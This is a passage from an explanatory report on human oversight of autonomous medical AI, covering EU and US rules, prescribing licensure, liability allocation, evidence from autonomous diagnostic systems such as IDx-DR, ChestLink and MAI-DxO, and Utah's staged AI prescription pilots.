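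Under Article 26, a hospital deploying the system would have to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It would also have to monitor the system, suspend it if it presented a serious risk, tell the developer about serious incidents and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. A deployer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

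Article 26 can require human approval even where Article 14 does not, because it obliges organizations using an AI system to follow the developer's instructions. If those instructions require a doctor to approve each renewal, a hospital that switches off approval is breaking Article 26, however good its own test results are.

The AI Act became law in August 2024 and originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them:

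| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Agreed new date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under the new timetable, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind a bank or hospital in December 2026. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties would not apply directly. A hospital that signs a five-year contract now should still make sure the software has a working override and keeps logs, because the duties could begin well before the contract ends.

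### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

US federal agencies have their own intervention rule in Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The memorandum covers *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. This could include a system that recommends treatment at a Veterans Affairs hospital, but the memorandum does not apply to private clinics or banks.

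The memorandum requires agencies to test a high-impact system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. They must provide human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use, and a fail-safe where practicable. People harmed by the system should have access to human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The memorandum does not require human approval of every action. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt these practices, and they must stop using a system that does not comply unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

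M-25-21 replaced a stricter-sounding memorandum from 2024. Executive Order 14434 changes the name from AI to super intelligence but keeps the legal definition of AI, so the new name does not by itself repeal M-25-21. But OMB can replace the memorandum without a vote in Congress, so an agency should check OMB's current list of memoranda before it relies on the 2025 wording.

### When decision support becomes a medical device

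The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded certain *clinical decision support*, software that helps clinicians make decisions about patients. To qualify, a software function must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
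3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The 2022 version generally treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device. Under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other conditions. The agency could reverse this enforcement policy without a change in the statute.

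The fourth condition depends heavily on what the screen shows. "Renew" with a green tick gives the doctor almost no information. The clinic's system would be much more likely to meet the condition if it listed the unchanged dose, the date and value of the last potassium test, the medicines it had checked and any missing records. The FDA also recommends describing how the software reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in testing. Software for urgent decisions has trouble meeting the condition because the clinician has no time to review the reasons.

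If the clinic removes the doctor and lets the same software send renewals by itself, the third condition fails because no professional receives a recommendation, and the fourth fails because no one reviews its basis. The software no longer qualifies for the exclusion, even though the model, the data and the error rate have not changed. On the clinical scale, the exclusion might be available at A1 and perhaps A2, but not at A3.

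If software loses the exclusion, its intended use and risk determine whether the developer needs FDA permission. The FDA exempts many low-risk devices from review before sale. A program that only books appointments is probably administrative software, which Congress excluded separately, but software that decides whether a patient continues to take a drug is much closer to treatment. The FDA can still authorise autonomous software, and has authorised some systems to reach a diagnosis without a clinician.

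The exclusion gives developers an incentive to keep a clinician in the process, since doing so can spare them the cost of FDA review, but it requires only that the clinician be able to review the reasons. The FDA does not measure how often clinicians do so or how many errors they catch. The AMA has called for risk-based oversight of generative AI. Under that approach, a developer would need evidence about how the system and its reviewers perform together.

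### Who may write a prescription

Even a system with FDA authorisation may have no right to prescribe, because the FDA decides whether a device may go on the market and each US state decides who may practise medicine there. Under federal law, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only if a practitioner licensed by law to administer it has prescribed it. For controlled drugs such as opioids, the practitioner must also act for a legitimate medical purpose and normally needs a federal registration. To prescribe these drugs electronically, she must prove her identity with two factors, such as a password and a fingerprint. A clinic that let an AI agent use her credentials would defeat the purpose of that check.

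EU rules on recognising prescriptions from other member states similarly define a prescription as one issued by a member of a regulated health profession.

Many clinics let nurses or pharmacists renew prescriptions under a protocol that a doctor has signed. The safest reading is that such a protocol does not authorise an AI system, even if it does the same job, unless state law expressly allows it. These arrangements delegate work to people, who have their own training, licences and duties, and most of the rules predate software that could take the role. Utah has waived some of its rules for supervised pilot programmes, which would have been unnecessary if existing law had clearly allowed them.

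Unlike most licensing law, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let AI count as a practitioner eligible to prescribe. The AI would need both state authorisation and FDA approval, clearance or authorisation.

The AMA wants prescribing to remain with physicians. Its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* describes a new policy that excludes AI, and in June the AMA adopted policies that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), a proposal for the AMA's annual meeting, called for model legislation against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing. It also sought to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The AMA's members would compete with such systems, and its positions are not binding unless a legislature adopts them.

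Licensing protects patients in a way that a test result cannot, because a medical board can investigate a doctor, restrict her practice or take away her licence. If a system prescribes without a licence holder, the state needs another way to stop it everywhere at once.

### Who is liable when no one approved the action

Suppose the clinic's system renews a tablet for a patient whose potassium is dangerously high, and her heart stops. In the US, she or her family could sue the doctor, the clinic and the developer, and a different legal test would apply to each. Courts have decided few cases about AI that acts alone, so the last column is partly a prediction.

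| Party | What the patient usually has to prove | If nobody approved the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Her care fell below that of a reasonable doctor | She made no decision about this patient, but may answer for a protocol she signed or a warning she ignored |
| Clinic | Its staff were negligent, or it was careless in choosing, setting up or monitoring the system | Its own decision to remove approval becomes the main issue |
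| Developer | The software was defective, or its warnings were inadequate | It can no longer say that the doctor should have caught the error, but may blame the clinic's settings |

If a doctor approves the renewal, she is the easiest person to blame. The Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for their use of AI. A lawyer can ask her why she did not open the blood result, and a jury will understand that question more easily than one about training data. Automation bias is a weak excuse, because her review was meant to resist it.

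AI advice can also increase a doctor's legal risk when she disagrees with it. In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues (2025), mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if AI had flagged it. A doctor who expects that reaction has a reason to follow the system even when she doubts it, which makes her less useful as an independent check.

Without her, more of the responsibility is likely to move to the clinic. An employer normally answers for its employees' negligence, but software is not an employee, so the patient would focus on what the clinic did, such as whether it tested the system on its own patients and whether it knew that the laboratory connection had failed. The documents from earlier steps, such as the stated tolerance and the test results, could help the clinic show that it acted reasonably, but they could also be evidence that it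 knowingly exceeded its own limit.

A deployer is unlikely to escape liability by blaming the agent. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity responsible for what it said. The tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer who had relied on the chatbot's wrong advice about fares.

For drugs and many devices, US manufacturers can often meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, whom courts call a "learned intermediary", and who then advises the patient. A developer whose system acts without a doctor has no such intermediary, and may have to warn the clinic or the patient directly. US courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product under product liability law, which makes it harder for patients to sue.

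### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive states that software, including AI, is a product. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured patient does not have to prove that the developer was careless. She must still prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them. This is hard when few people can inspect the system, so a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has made a plausible case. If the developer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and proving it would be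 excessively difficult for technical reasons.

A doctor's signature does not reduce what the developer owes the patient. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause the harm, the developer remains fully liable to the patient, although it may recover some of the money from the third party. The developer also cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient.

The directive does not normally apply to a clinic, because the clinic provides care and did not make the software. But a clinic can count as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies the system outside the developer's control and then puts it into use. Retraining the model on local records might qualify. Switching off a required approval might too, if it changed the system's purpose or risk, though a court would have to decide.

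For other mistakes, such as poor monitoring, the patient must still rely on national law, which usually requires fault. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some of these claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. A European patient may therefore find it easier to sue the developer than the hospital that removed the human check.

### The AMA's frameworks for agentic AI and liability

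The US has no comparable federal statute. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that industry groups have issued guidance on AI agents in the absence of federal regulation. The AMA released its framework in October. Its starting principle is that an agent needs supporting evidence before it performs clinical functions and must keep performing well afterwards. The framework's four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does. Bruce describes the questions as a guide to liability and licensure.

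These questions connect permission to responsibility. Besides listing the ten drugs the system may renew, the clinic would have to name the patients and conditions, produce the evidence, and say who is responsible for a wrong renewal that no doctor has seen. If it cannot name anyone, it has a good reason to keep requiring human approval.

The framework is hard to reconcile with the policies the AMA adopted in June. If AI should never be an autonomous decision-maker, there is little need to ask what evidence would justify giving it clinical authority. The two could be read together as allowing an agent to carry out a bounded clinical task while a physician remains responsible for the patient's care, which would permit some A3 actions but not A4.

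On 29 October, the AMA followed with a separate framework on liability. Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, reports that it builds on the earlier guidance. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, the framework sets out how physicians, developers and health systems should share responsibility, and criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses.

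An *indemnification clause* is a promise by one party to cover another's legal losses. If the clinic's contract requires it to indemnify the developer, the clinic will pay even if the patient wins her case against the developer. The developer then has less reason to fix the fault, and the clinic may be unable to investigate it because the developer controls the model and its test data. A better contract would make each side pay for what it controls. The developer would cover losses caused by defects in the model, and the clinic would cover those caused by its settings, its records and its decision to remove human approval.

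The AMA's argument for moving liability towards developers and hospitals has some merit, because a doctor who has 20 seconds for each renewal and cannot inspect the model has little control over whether it is safe. However, the AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in that outcome.

### Why a deployer may keep an ineffective reviewer

Liability can make a weak human check valuable to the organisation that pays for it. In the earlier example, 100,000 renewals had an error rate of 0.1% and the reviewer caught 15% of the errors. Suppose the clinic group would pay for 90% of the harm if the system acted alone, but only 30% if a doctor had signed. These shares are invented, and real ones would depend on the contracts, the insurance and the court.

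| | System acts alone | Weak reviewer signs |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to patients | $1,000,000 | $850,000 |
| Cost of review | $0 | $500,000 |
| Total cost | $1,000,000 | $1,350,000 |
| Group's share of the harm | 90% | 30% |
| Cost to the group | $900,000 | $755,000 |

The review raises the total cost but saves the group $145,000. Most of the saving comes from moving the cost of harm onto the doctors' insurers, the developer and patients who never receive compensation. In this example, the group gains from the signature whenever signing cuts the group's share of that cost below about 47%. Neither arrangement meets the group's safety limit.

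The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a reviewer in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the reviewer takes the blame and protects the organisation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The effect is weaker if the group employs its doctors, because it will usually have to pay for their negligence too, and stronger if they are contractors with their own insurance. Banks are less able to shift these losses. US law generally limits a consumer's loss from unauthorised electronic transfers to $50 if she promptly reports a stolen card or password, and leaves most of the rest with the bank. A bank that relies on an ineffective reviewer to stop such transfers therefore pays for most of what the reviewer misses.

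Liability can also discourage a clinic from testing how well its reviewers catch errors. If it plants errors and learns that doctors catch 15% of them, a patient's lawyer may later obtain the result. US law offers some protection for safety data that providers report to patient safety organisations, but the clinic needs legal advice before it begins on whether its tests qualify. A clinic that never tests its reviewers may still be liable, since a court may find that a reasonable clinic would have tested a safeguard that patients depended on.

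Legislators could reduce the problem by crediting deployers for the measured performance of their safeguards rather than for a signature alone. Until they do, a clinic may have sound legal reasons to keep a reviewer who adds little safety. It should record those reasons separately from its safety case.

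## Medical systems that diagnose without a clinician's review

A few AI systems already give medical results that no clinician has checked. The best documented ones read images. Their developers had to decide how many errors were acceptable and then test whether the system stayed within that limit, so these systems are examples of how a threshold for acting without human approval works in practice.

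### An eye test in a primary care office

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called *diabetic retinopathy*, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, so people with diabetes need regular eye exams, but fewer than half get them on schedule.

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, lets primary care offices test for diabetic retinopathy. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and the software reports that it has detected more than mild retinopathy, that it has not, or that the photographs are too poor to use. In April 2018, the FDA authorised it for people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It was the first AI in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to diagnose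 without a clinician also interpreting the image.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. The researchers enrolled 900 patients at ten US primary care sites. Existing staff who had never photographed eyes ran the system after four hours of training. A certified photographer then took a second set of pictures, which covered more than twice as much of the retina. Three expert readers graded those pictures without knowing the system's result, and their majority verdict was the reference standard.

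IDx, the developer, paid for the trial, and its founder was the lead author. To protect the result, an outside contractor locked the software before the first patient arrived and kept the company away from the system and its results until the end. The researchers had also fixed their performance goals in advance, after discussing them with the FDA:

| Measure | What it counts | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
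| Sensitivity | Patients with more than mild retinopathy whom the system flagged | 85% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | Other patients whom the system cleared | 82.5% | 90.7% |

The uncertainty range for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be slightly below the goal. The formal statistical test was easier to pass, since the researchers only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%.

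The system missed 25 of the 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy, but it flagged all 16 with the most advanced form and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed a threat to their sight. Most of the patients it missed therefore had less severe disease, which a test the following year might still catch in time.

A nearly identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the more demanding reference standard and to photographs taken by ordinary clinic staff. A buyer relying on the laboratory figure would have expected about six misses among those 198 patients.

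### Where each result leads

A patient with a positive result sees an eye specialist for an examination before any treatment. In the trial, 65 of the 238 positive results were false alarms. Each would have meant some worry and an appointment for the patient, but not an unnecessary operation.

If the photographs are poor, the operator tries up to three times, then widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries up to three times more. The system still could not read the photographs of 33 of the 852 patients, and 10 of those 33 had more than mild retinopathy. If a clinic sends all 33 to a specialist, 183 of the 208 patients with more than mild retinopathy (88%) reach one. If it treats unreadable photographs as normal, the share falls to 83%.

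The system has the most authority when it finds nothing, because then nobody else looks at the photographs. In the trial, 25 of the 581 patients who received this result (about one in 23) actually had more than mild retinopathy. The proportion should be lower in an ordinary clinic, because the researchers recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes.

A negative result also covers only one disease. The specialist readers noted 11 patients with a feature that can indicate glaucoma, and the system did not flag six of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had glaucoma. An eye doctor might have noticed it during a normal examination, so a clinic should tell patients that the test does not replace an eye examination.

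### Evidence from routine use

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that more than 1,000 clinics have installed the system, according to the manufacturer. The manufacturer also accepts liability by contract for the system's diagnoses, which the article calls exceptional. This contractual liability removes one reason for a clinic to keep an ineffective reviewer.

Measured accuracy depends heavily on the criteria used to define the disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a test of an earlier version of the system on patients in a Dutch diabetes care programme. Three specialists graded the same photographs under two sets of criteria. The system's sensitivity was 91% under one set and 68% under the other.

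Under the second set, 97% of patients with a negative result were free of referable disease. A system can reach that figure while missing nearly a third of cases, because most patients in the programme did not have referable disease. A deployer should therefore ask for the sensitivity as well.

*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* also describes the system's use outside the US trial's population, on patients admitted to a specialist diabetes centre in Karlsburg, Germany. These patients probably have more advanced diabetes than people who visit a primary care office, so a hospital needs to run its own test before relying on the trial's figures.

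The main benefit may be that more people get tested. Suppose 100 of a clinic's patients have more than mild retinopathy and half of them see an eye doctor. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. Even at 73%, the doctors would find about 37 of the 100, while a system that tested all 100 during routine visits would find about 87.

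A randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues, published in 2024, supports the point about access. It used autonomous AI to examine the eyes of people with diabetes aged 8 to 21, who were below the minimum age of 22 in the FDA's 2018 authorisation. All 81 patients offered the test at their diabetes clinic completed it, while 22% of those referred to an eye doctor completed an eye exam. But only 16 of the 25 patients with an abnormal result went on to see a specialist, so clinics that use the test also need staff to follow up with patients who don't.

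### Reporting normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, scores each chest X-ray for how likely it is to be normal. If the score is high enough, it writes the final report itself. Otherwise, it leaves the X-ray to a radiologist.

The score at which it takes over is its *operating point*. To choose one, a hospital can run the software on old X-rays with known answers, decide what share of abnormal ones it can bear to miss, and find the least strict cut-off that stays within that share. A stricter cut-off misses less disease but leaves radiologists with more to read. (This is deferral with a single threshold.)

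*Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* shows how steep the trade-off can be. The study tested a commercial system on 1,670 consecutive X-rays from two Dutch hospitals, 479 of them normal. It compared a strict cut-off with the one that the vendor recommends:

| Cut-off | X-rays scored as normal | Abnormal ones among them | Share of abnormal X-rays missed | Reading work saved |
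|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 314 | 60 | 5% | 15.1% |
| Vendor's default | 753 | 311 | 26% | 36.2% |

The default cut-off would more than double the number of X-rays that radiologists wouldn't have to read, but 251 of the 439 extra X-rays were abnormal. A cut-off like that may be harmless when a radiologist reads every image and uses the software as a prompt, but it would be reckless if nobody read the images that the software cleared. A hospital that switches from assistance to autonomous reporting therefore has to choose the cut-off again.

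Even 60 abnormal X-rays among 314 is a lot. The harm from missing them would depend on what the abnormalities were, since an old scar and a new tumour can both make an X-ray abnormal. Hospitals should count dangerous misses separately, as the eye trial did.

Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink itself in 2023, on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It missed 10 of 1,100 abnormal images, or 0.9%. Because it was so cautious, it could have reported only 120 of the normal X-rays without a clinician's review, or 7.8% of all the X-rays. A small hospital might reasonably ask whether that saving justifies the work of installing and monitoring the system.

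Software can take over much more of the work where most people are healthy. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reviews studies in which the share of X-rays that software could handle alone ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. The median sensitivity was 97.8%, but the number of missed cases also depends on how many X-rays are abnormal. If 2% of 100,000 X-rays in a screening programme are abnormal, a system with that sensitivity misses 44 of them. If 70% are abnormal, as in a busy hospital, it misses 1,540. A hospital therefore can't assume that it will save as much work, or miss as few abnormal X-rays, as a screening programme.

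Oxipit obtained a European CE mark for ChestLink in 2022 as a Class IIb device, one step above IDx-DR's European class. The mark allows Oxipit to sell ChestLink for autonomous reporting in the EU, though national rules may still require a doctor to sign the report. The mark does not apply in the US, where software that analyses medical images cannot use the exclusion for decision support, so autonomous reporting needs FDA authorisation.

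### Mammograms with one reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial compared AI-supported mammogram reading with the usual reading by two radiologists. It involved far more patients but gave the software much less authority, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

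*The Lancet* published the final results in January 2026:

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists with AI support found more cancers while doing 44% less reading, and that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This suggests that the radiologists were finding dangerous cancers early, not just more growths that would never have caused trouble.

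The rate of *interval cancers*, which appear between screenings, is the best check on whether less human reading caused more cancers to be missed. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the uncertainty range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial can't show that AI support reduces interval cancers. It did rule out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to do.

A screening programme that also dropped the remaining radiologist for low scores could miss cancers. A Norwegian study compared two versions of a model with the same ten-point scale. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer version to 93.5%. If nobody had read the mammograms with lower scores, the programme could have missed about one in eight of these cancers with the older version and about one in 15 with the newer one. A programme could set a lower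 cut-off for leaving mammograms unread, but it would have to test that cut-off and retest it after each software update.

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, comes closer to measuring what the AI can do by itself. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any examination that the AI scored above a set limit went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had selected it. This let Dembrower and colleagues calculate how many cancers different combinations of readers would have found. Among about 55,000 women, the two radiologists detected 250 cancers, one radiologist plus AI detected 261, and AI as the only reader detected 246. This is a strong result for the software, but radiologists at the consensus meeting still decided which women to call back, so the AI-only result also depended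 on their judgment.

The NHS in Britain has begun recruiting for EDITH, the largest trial of AI-assisted mammography so far, which will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Why these systems were possible to test

The three systems hold different amounts of authority, but their designs are alike:

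| System | What it settles by itself | Where doubtful cases go | How researchers count its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore | Whether photographs show more than mild retinopathy | New photographs, then a specialist | Experts grade better photographs |
| ChestLink | That an X-ray is normal | A radiologist | Specialists read the same X-rays |
| MASAI's software | Whether a second radiologist reads a mammogram | Two radiologists | Later tests confirm or rule out cancer |

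Each system performs one task on one kind of image. Researchers can therefore define which patients a test needs, such as adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and include enough of them to measure the error rate. The narrow task also limits the harm a system can do, because none of the three starts a treatment. Their worst error is to miss a disease, which regular screening could catch later. Patients who are already ill when they have a chest X-ray have less of this protection, which is a good reason for ChestLink's much stricter cut-off.

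Without a reference standard, nobody could have set a goal of 85% in advance or noticed that the system missed 25 patients. Setting a standard is harder for the prescription clinic, because two careful doctors can disagree about whether a renewal was wrong. Before it can copy these trials, the clinic has to get its doctors to agree on what counts as a wrong renewal and then apply that definition to a set of past requests.

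A system that answers only one question will miss whatever else is wrong with the patient, as the eye test missed signs of possible glaucoma. An AI that could investigate any complaint would avoid that problem, and some systems designed to do this now perform very well in tests.

### MAI-DxO and the hardest cases in medicine

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which investigates a case step by step, as a doctor would. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, in which a single language model plays five roles: one ranks the possible diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and one checks the others' work. Together they decide whether to ask a question,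 order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

The team built its test from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system or doctor being tested starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A second AI model holds the full file and reveals a finding only when asked. If the system or doctor orders a test that is not in the file, this model makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test wouldn't help. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

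Simulations like this can leak the answer, so doctors reviewed 508 of the second model's replies. They found eight that might be inappropriate and none that gave away the diagnosis. The researchers also held out the 56 newest cases, many of them published after the models' training ended, to check that the system wasn't just relying on memorized cases.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the journal's cases in the 2026 study. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. A version tuned to save money scored 81% on the hard cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

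This is strong evidence of competence because MAI-DxO had to work out what to ask, whereas earlier tests often gave the model a tidy summary and a list of possible answers. But the physicians worked alone, without the specialists a hospital would call in for a difficult case, so the gap would probably be smaller against a full team.

The scores also weaken the case for a doctor's veto. Suppose the system is right in 83% of hard cases and the doctor in 36%, and their errors are unrelated. When exactly one of them is right, it will be the system about nine times out of ten. A doctor who overruled the system whenever she disagreed would do far more harm than good. There is a good case for letting her consult such a system and for making her think hard before she rejects its answer.

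### What the scores leave open

The eye test can report that the photographs are unreadable, and ChestLink can pass an X-ray on, but every case in MAI-DxO's simulation ends with a diagnosis. The system got about 52 of the 304 hard cases wrong. Without a clinician reviewing every case, a hospital could send cases like those to a specialist only if the system was less confident about them, and an accuracy score doesn't show whether it was.

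The journal's cases were also unusual, because every patient had a condition worth writing about, whereas many people in a waiting room have nothing seriously wrong. A system that is good at finding rare diseases might order scans and biopsies for patients who need only reassurance, and published cases are a poor way to measure how often that would happen. The emergency cases are more typical, but an error rate of 20% is still high for a diagnosis that nobody checks. The system meets a relative standard by beating the physicians' 47%, but that doesn't mean it would meet an absolute limit on missed heart attacks.

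Real patients are also less reliable sources of information than the simulated record, which provided answers in clean clinical language. Patients may forget symptoms, lie about drinking or leave before a blood test. The simulations also left out treatment, and EconoTimes points out that they did not establish its quality or what would happen to patients in clinical care.

A separate study, published in *Science* in April, tested an OpenAI model in conditions closer to ordinary practice. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave the model real cases from the hospital's emergency department, at three points between triage and admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). But the hospital had already treated these patients, so the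 model relied on information staff had gathered, and its answers did not affect their care. Ardic (2026), a November review of AI agents in medicine, found relatively little testing of such systems on new patients in routine care.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at the same Boston hospital. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the study will concern triage in the emergency waiting room, where staff decide who needs help first. Triage is a much narrower task than diagnosing any possible disease, and it is easier to score. The researchers could set a limit in advance on the share of seriously ill patients the system assigns to wait, and send patients straight to a nurse when the system's assessment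 is uncertain.

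## Widening and withdrawing authority in stages

Researchers tested the diabetic eye system on 900 patients before the FDA let clinics rely on it alone. In Utah, by contrast, AI systems prescribe drugs to real patients from the start, with a physician approving every prescription. The state then allows lighter review as results come in.

A clinic can do the same with its own system. At first, a person must approve each action before the system takes it. The clinic then moves to reviewing every action soon after it takes effect, and later reviews only a sample. Before each move, the clinic has to know how much its results so far can prove, and it needs a way to return to the earlier stage.

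### Doctronic's renewals

Utah has a *regulatory sandbox*, a programme in which the state waives particular rules so that a company can test a product under supervision for a limited time. Doctronic, a health technology company, signed the state's first agreement on AI prescription renewals in October 2025 and opened the service early in 2026. The first term was 12 months, and the state had to approve any extension.

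The legal waiver is narrow. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division agrees not to act against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise prescription renewals, or against physicians merely because their names appear on the renewals. The agreement waives no federal law, and injured patients can still sue. Either side can end it at any time.

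A patient who wants a renewal proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription. It then asks her about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests, and decides whether to renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

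The system must pass a case to a physician if Surescripts shows a different dose, if other information conflicts, or if the case falls outside clinical guidelines. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI.

Under the signed agreement, physicians approve every renewal for the first 250 patients. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it is issued, and after that they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The state has since tightened the requirements for moving past the first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the Office must still approve the change.

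### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Renewing a drug relies on a clinician's earlier decision, but Nolla Health's system, which the company announced on 5 October 2026, makes the initial decision to prescribe. Utah is the first state to let an AI program prescribe without a doctor's visit, according to *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (Vohnoutka, 2026).

The system assesses photographs of the patient's face and her answers to set questions, then selects from treatments the state approved in advance. These include creams and gels containing tretinoin, clindamycin or azelaic acid. It may not prescribe any oral drug, including isotretinoin, an acne treatment that can cause severe birth defects. It must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne, organ impairment or another known reason to avoid the treatment.

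*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a pilot in which a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, the AI system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. The Office's FAQ gives a different schedule for pilots of this kind. Two physicians approve each prescription in the first stage, reviews are weekly in the second, and monthly samples of at least 10% are reviewed in the third.

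A patient given an unsuitable cream could use it for seven days under weekly review, but only a night or two under daily review.

A third company, Legion Health, renews psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. The table compares the three pilots, using the press account of Nolla's stages:

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric drugs | Start acne treatment |
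| Physician approves each one | First 250 in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Physician reviews a sample | 5–10% a month | Monthly | Weekly |
| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

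### Results and objections

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update on Doctronic, titled *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Where the AI and the physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as none, minor, or minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, though the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The Office had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited.

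These results are encouraging but limited. The update gives neither the number of renewals nor the agreement rate, and the company itself rated the disagreements. Physicians also had to authorise every renewal during those months, so the safety record can't show how the AI would have done alone.

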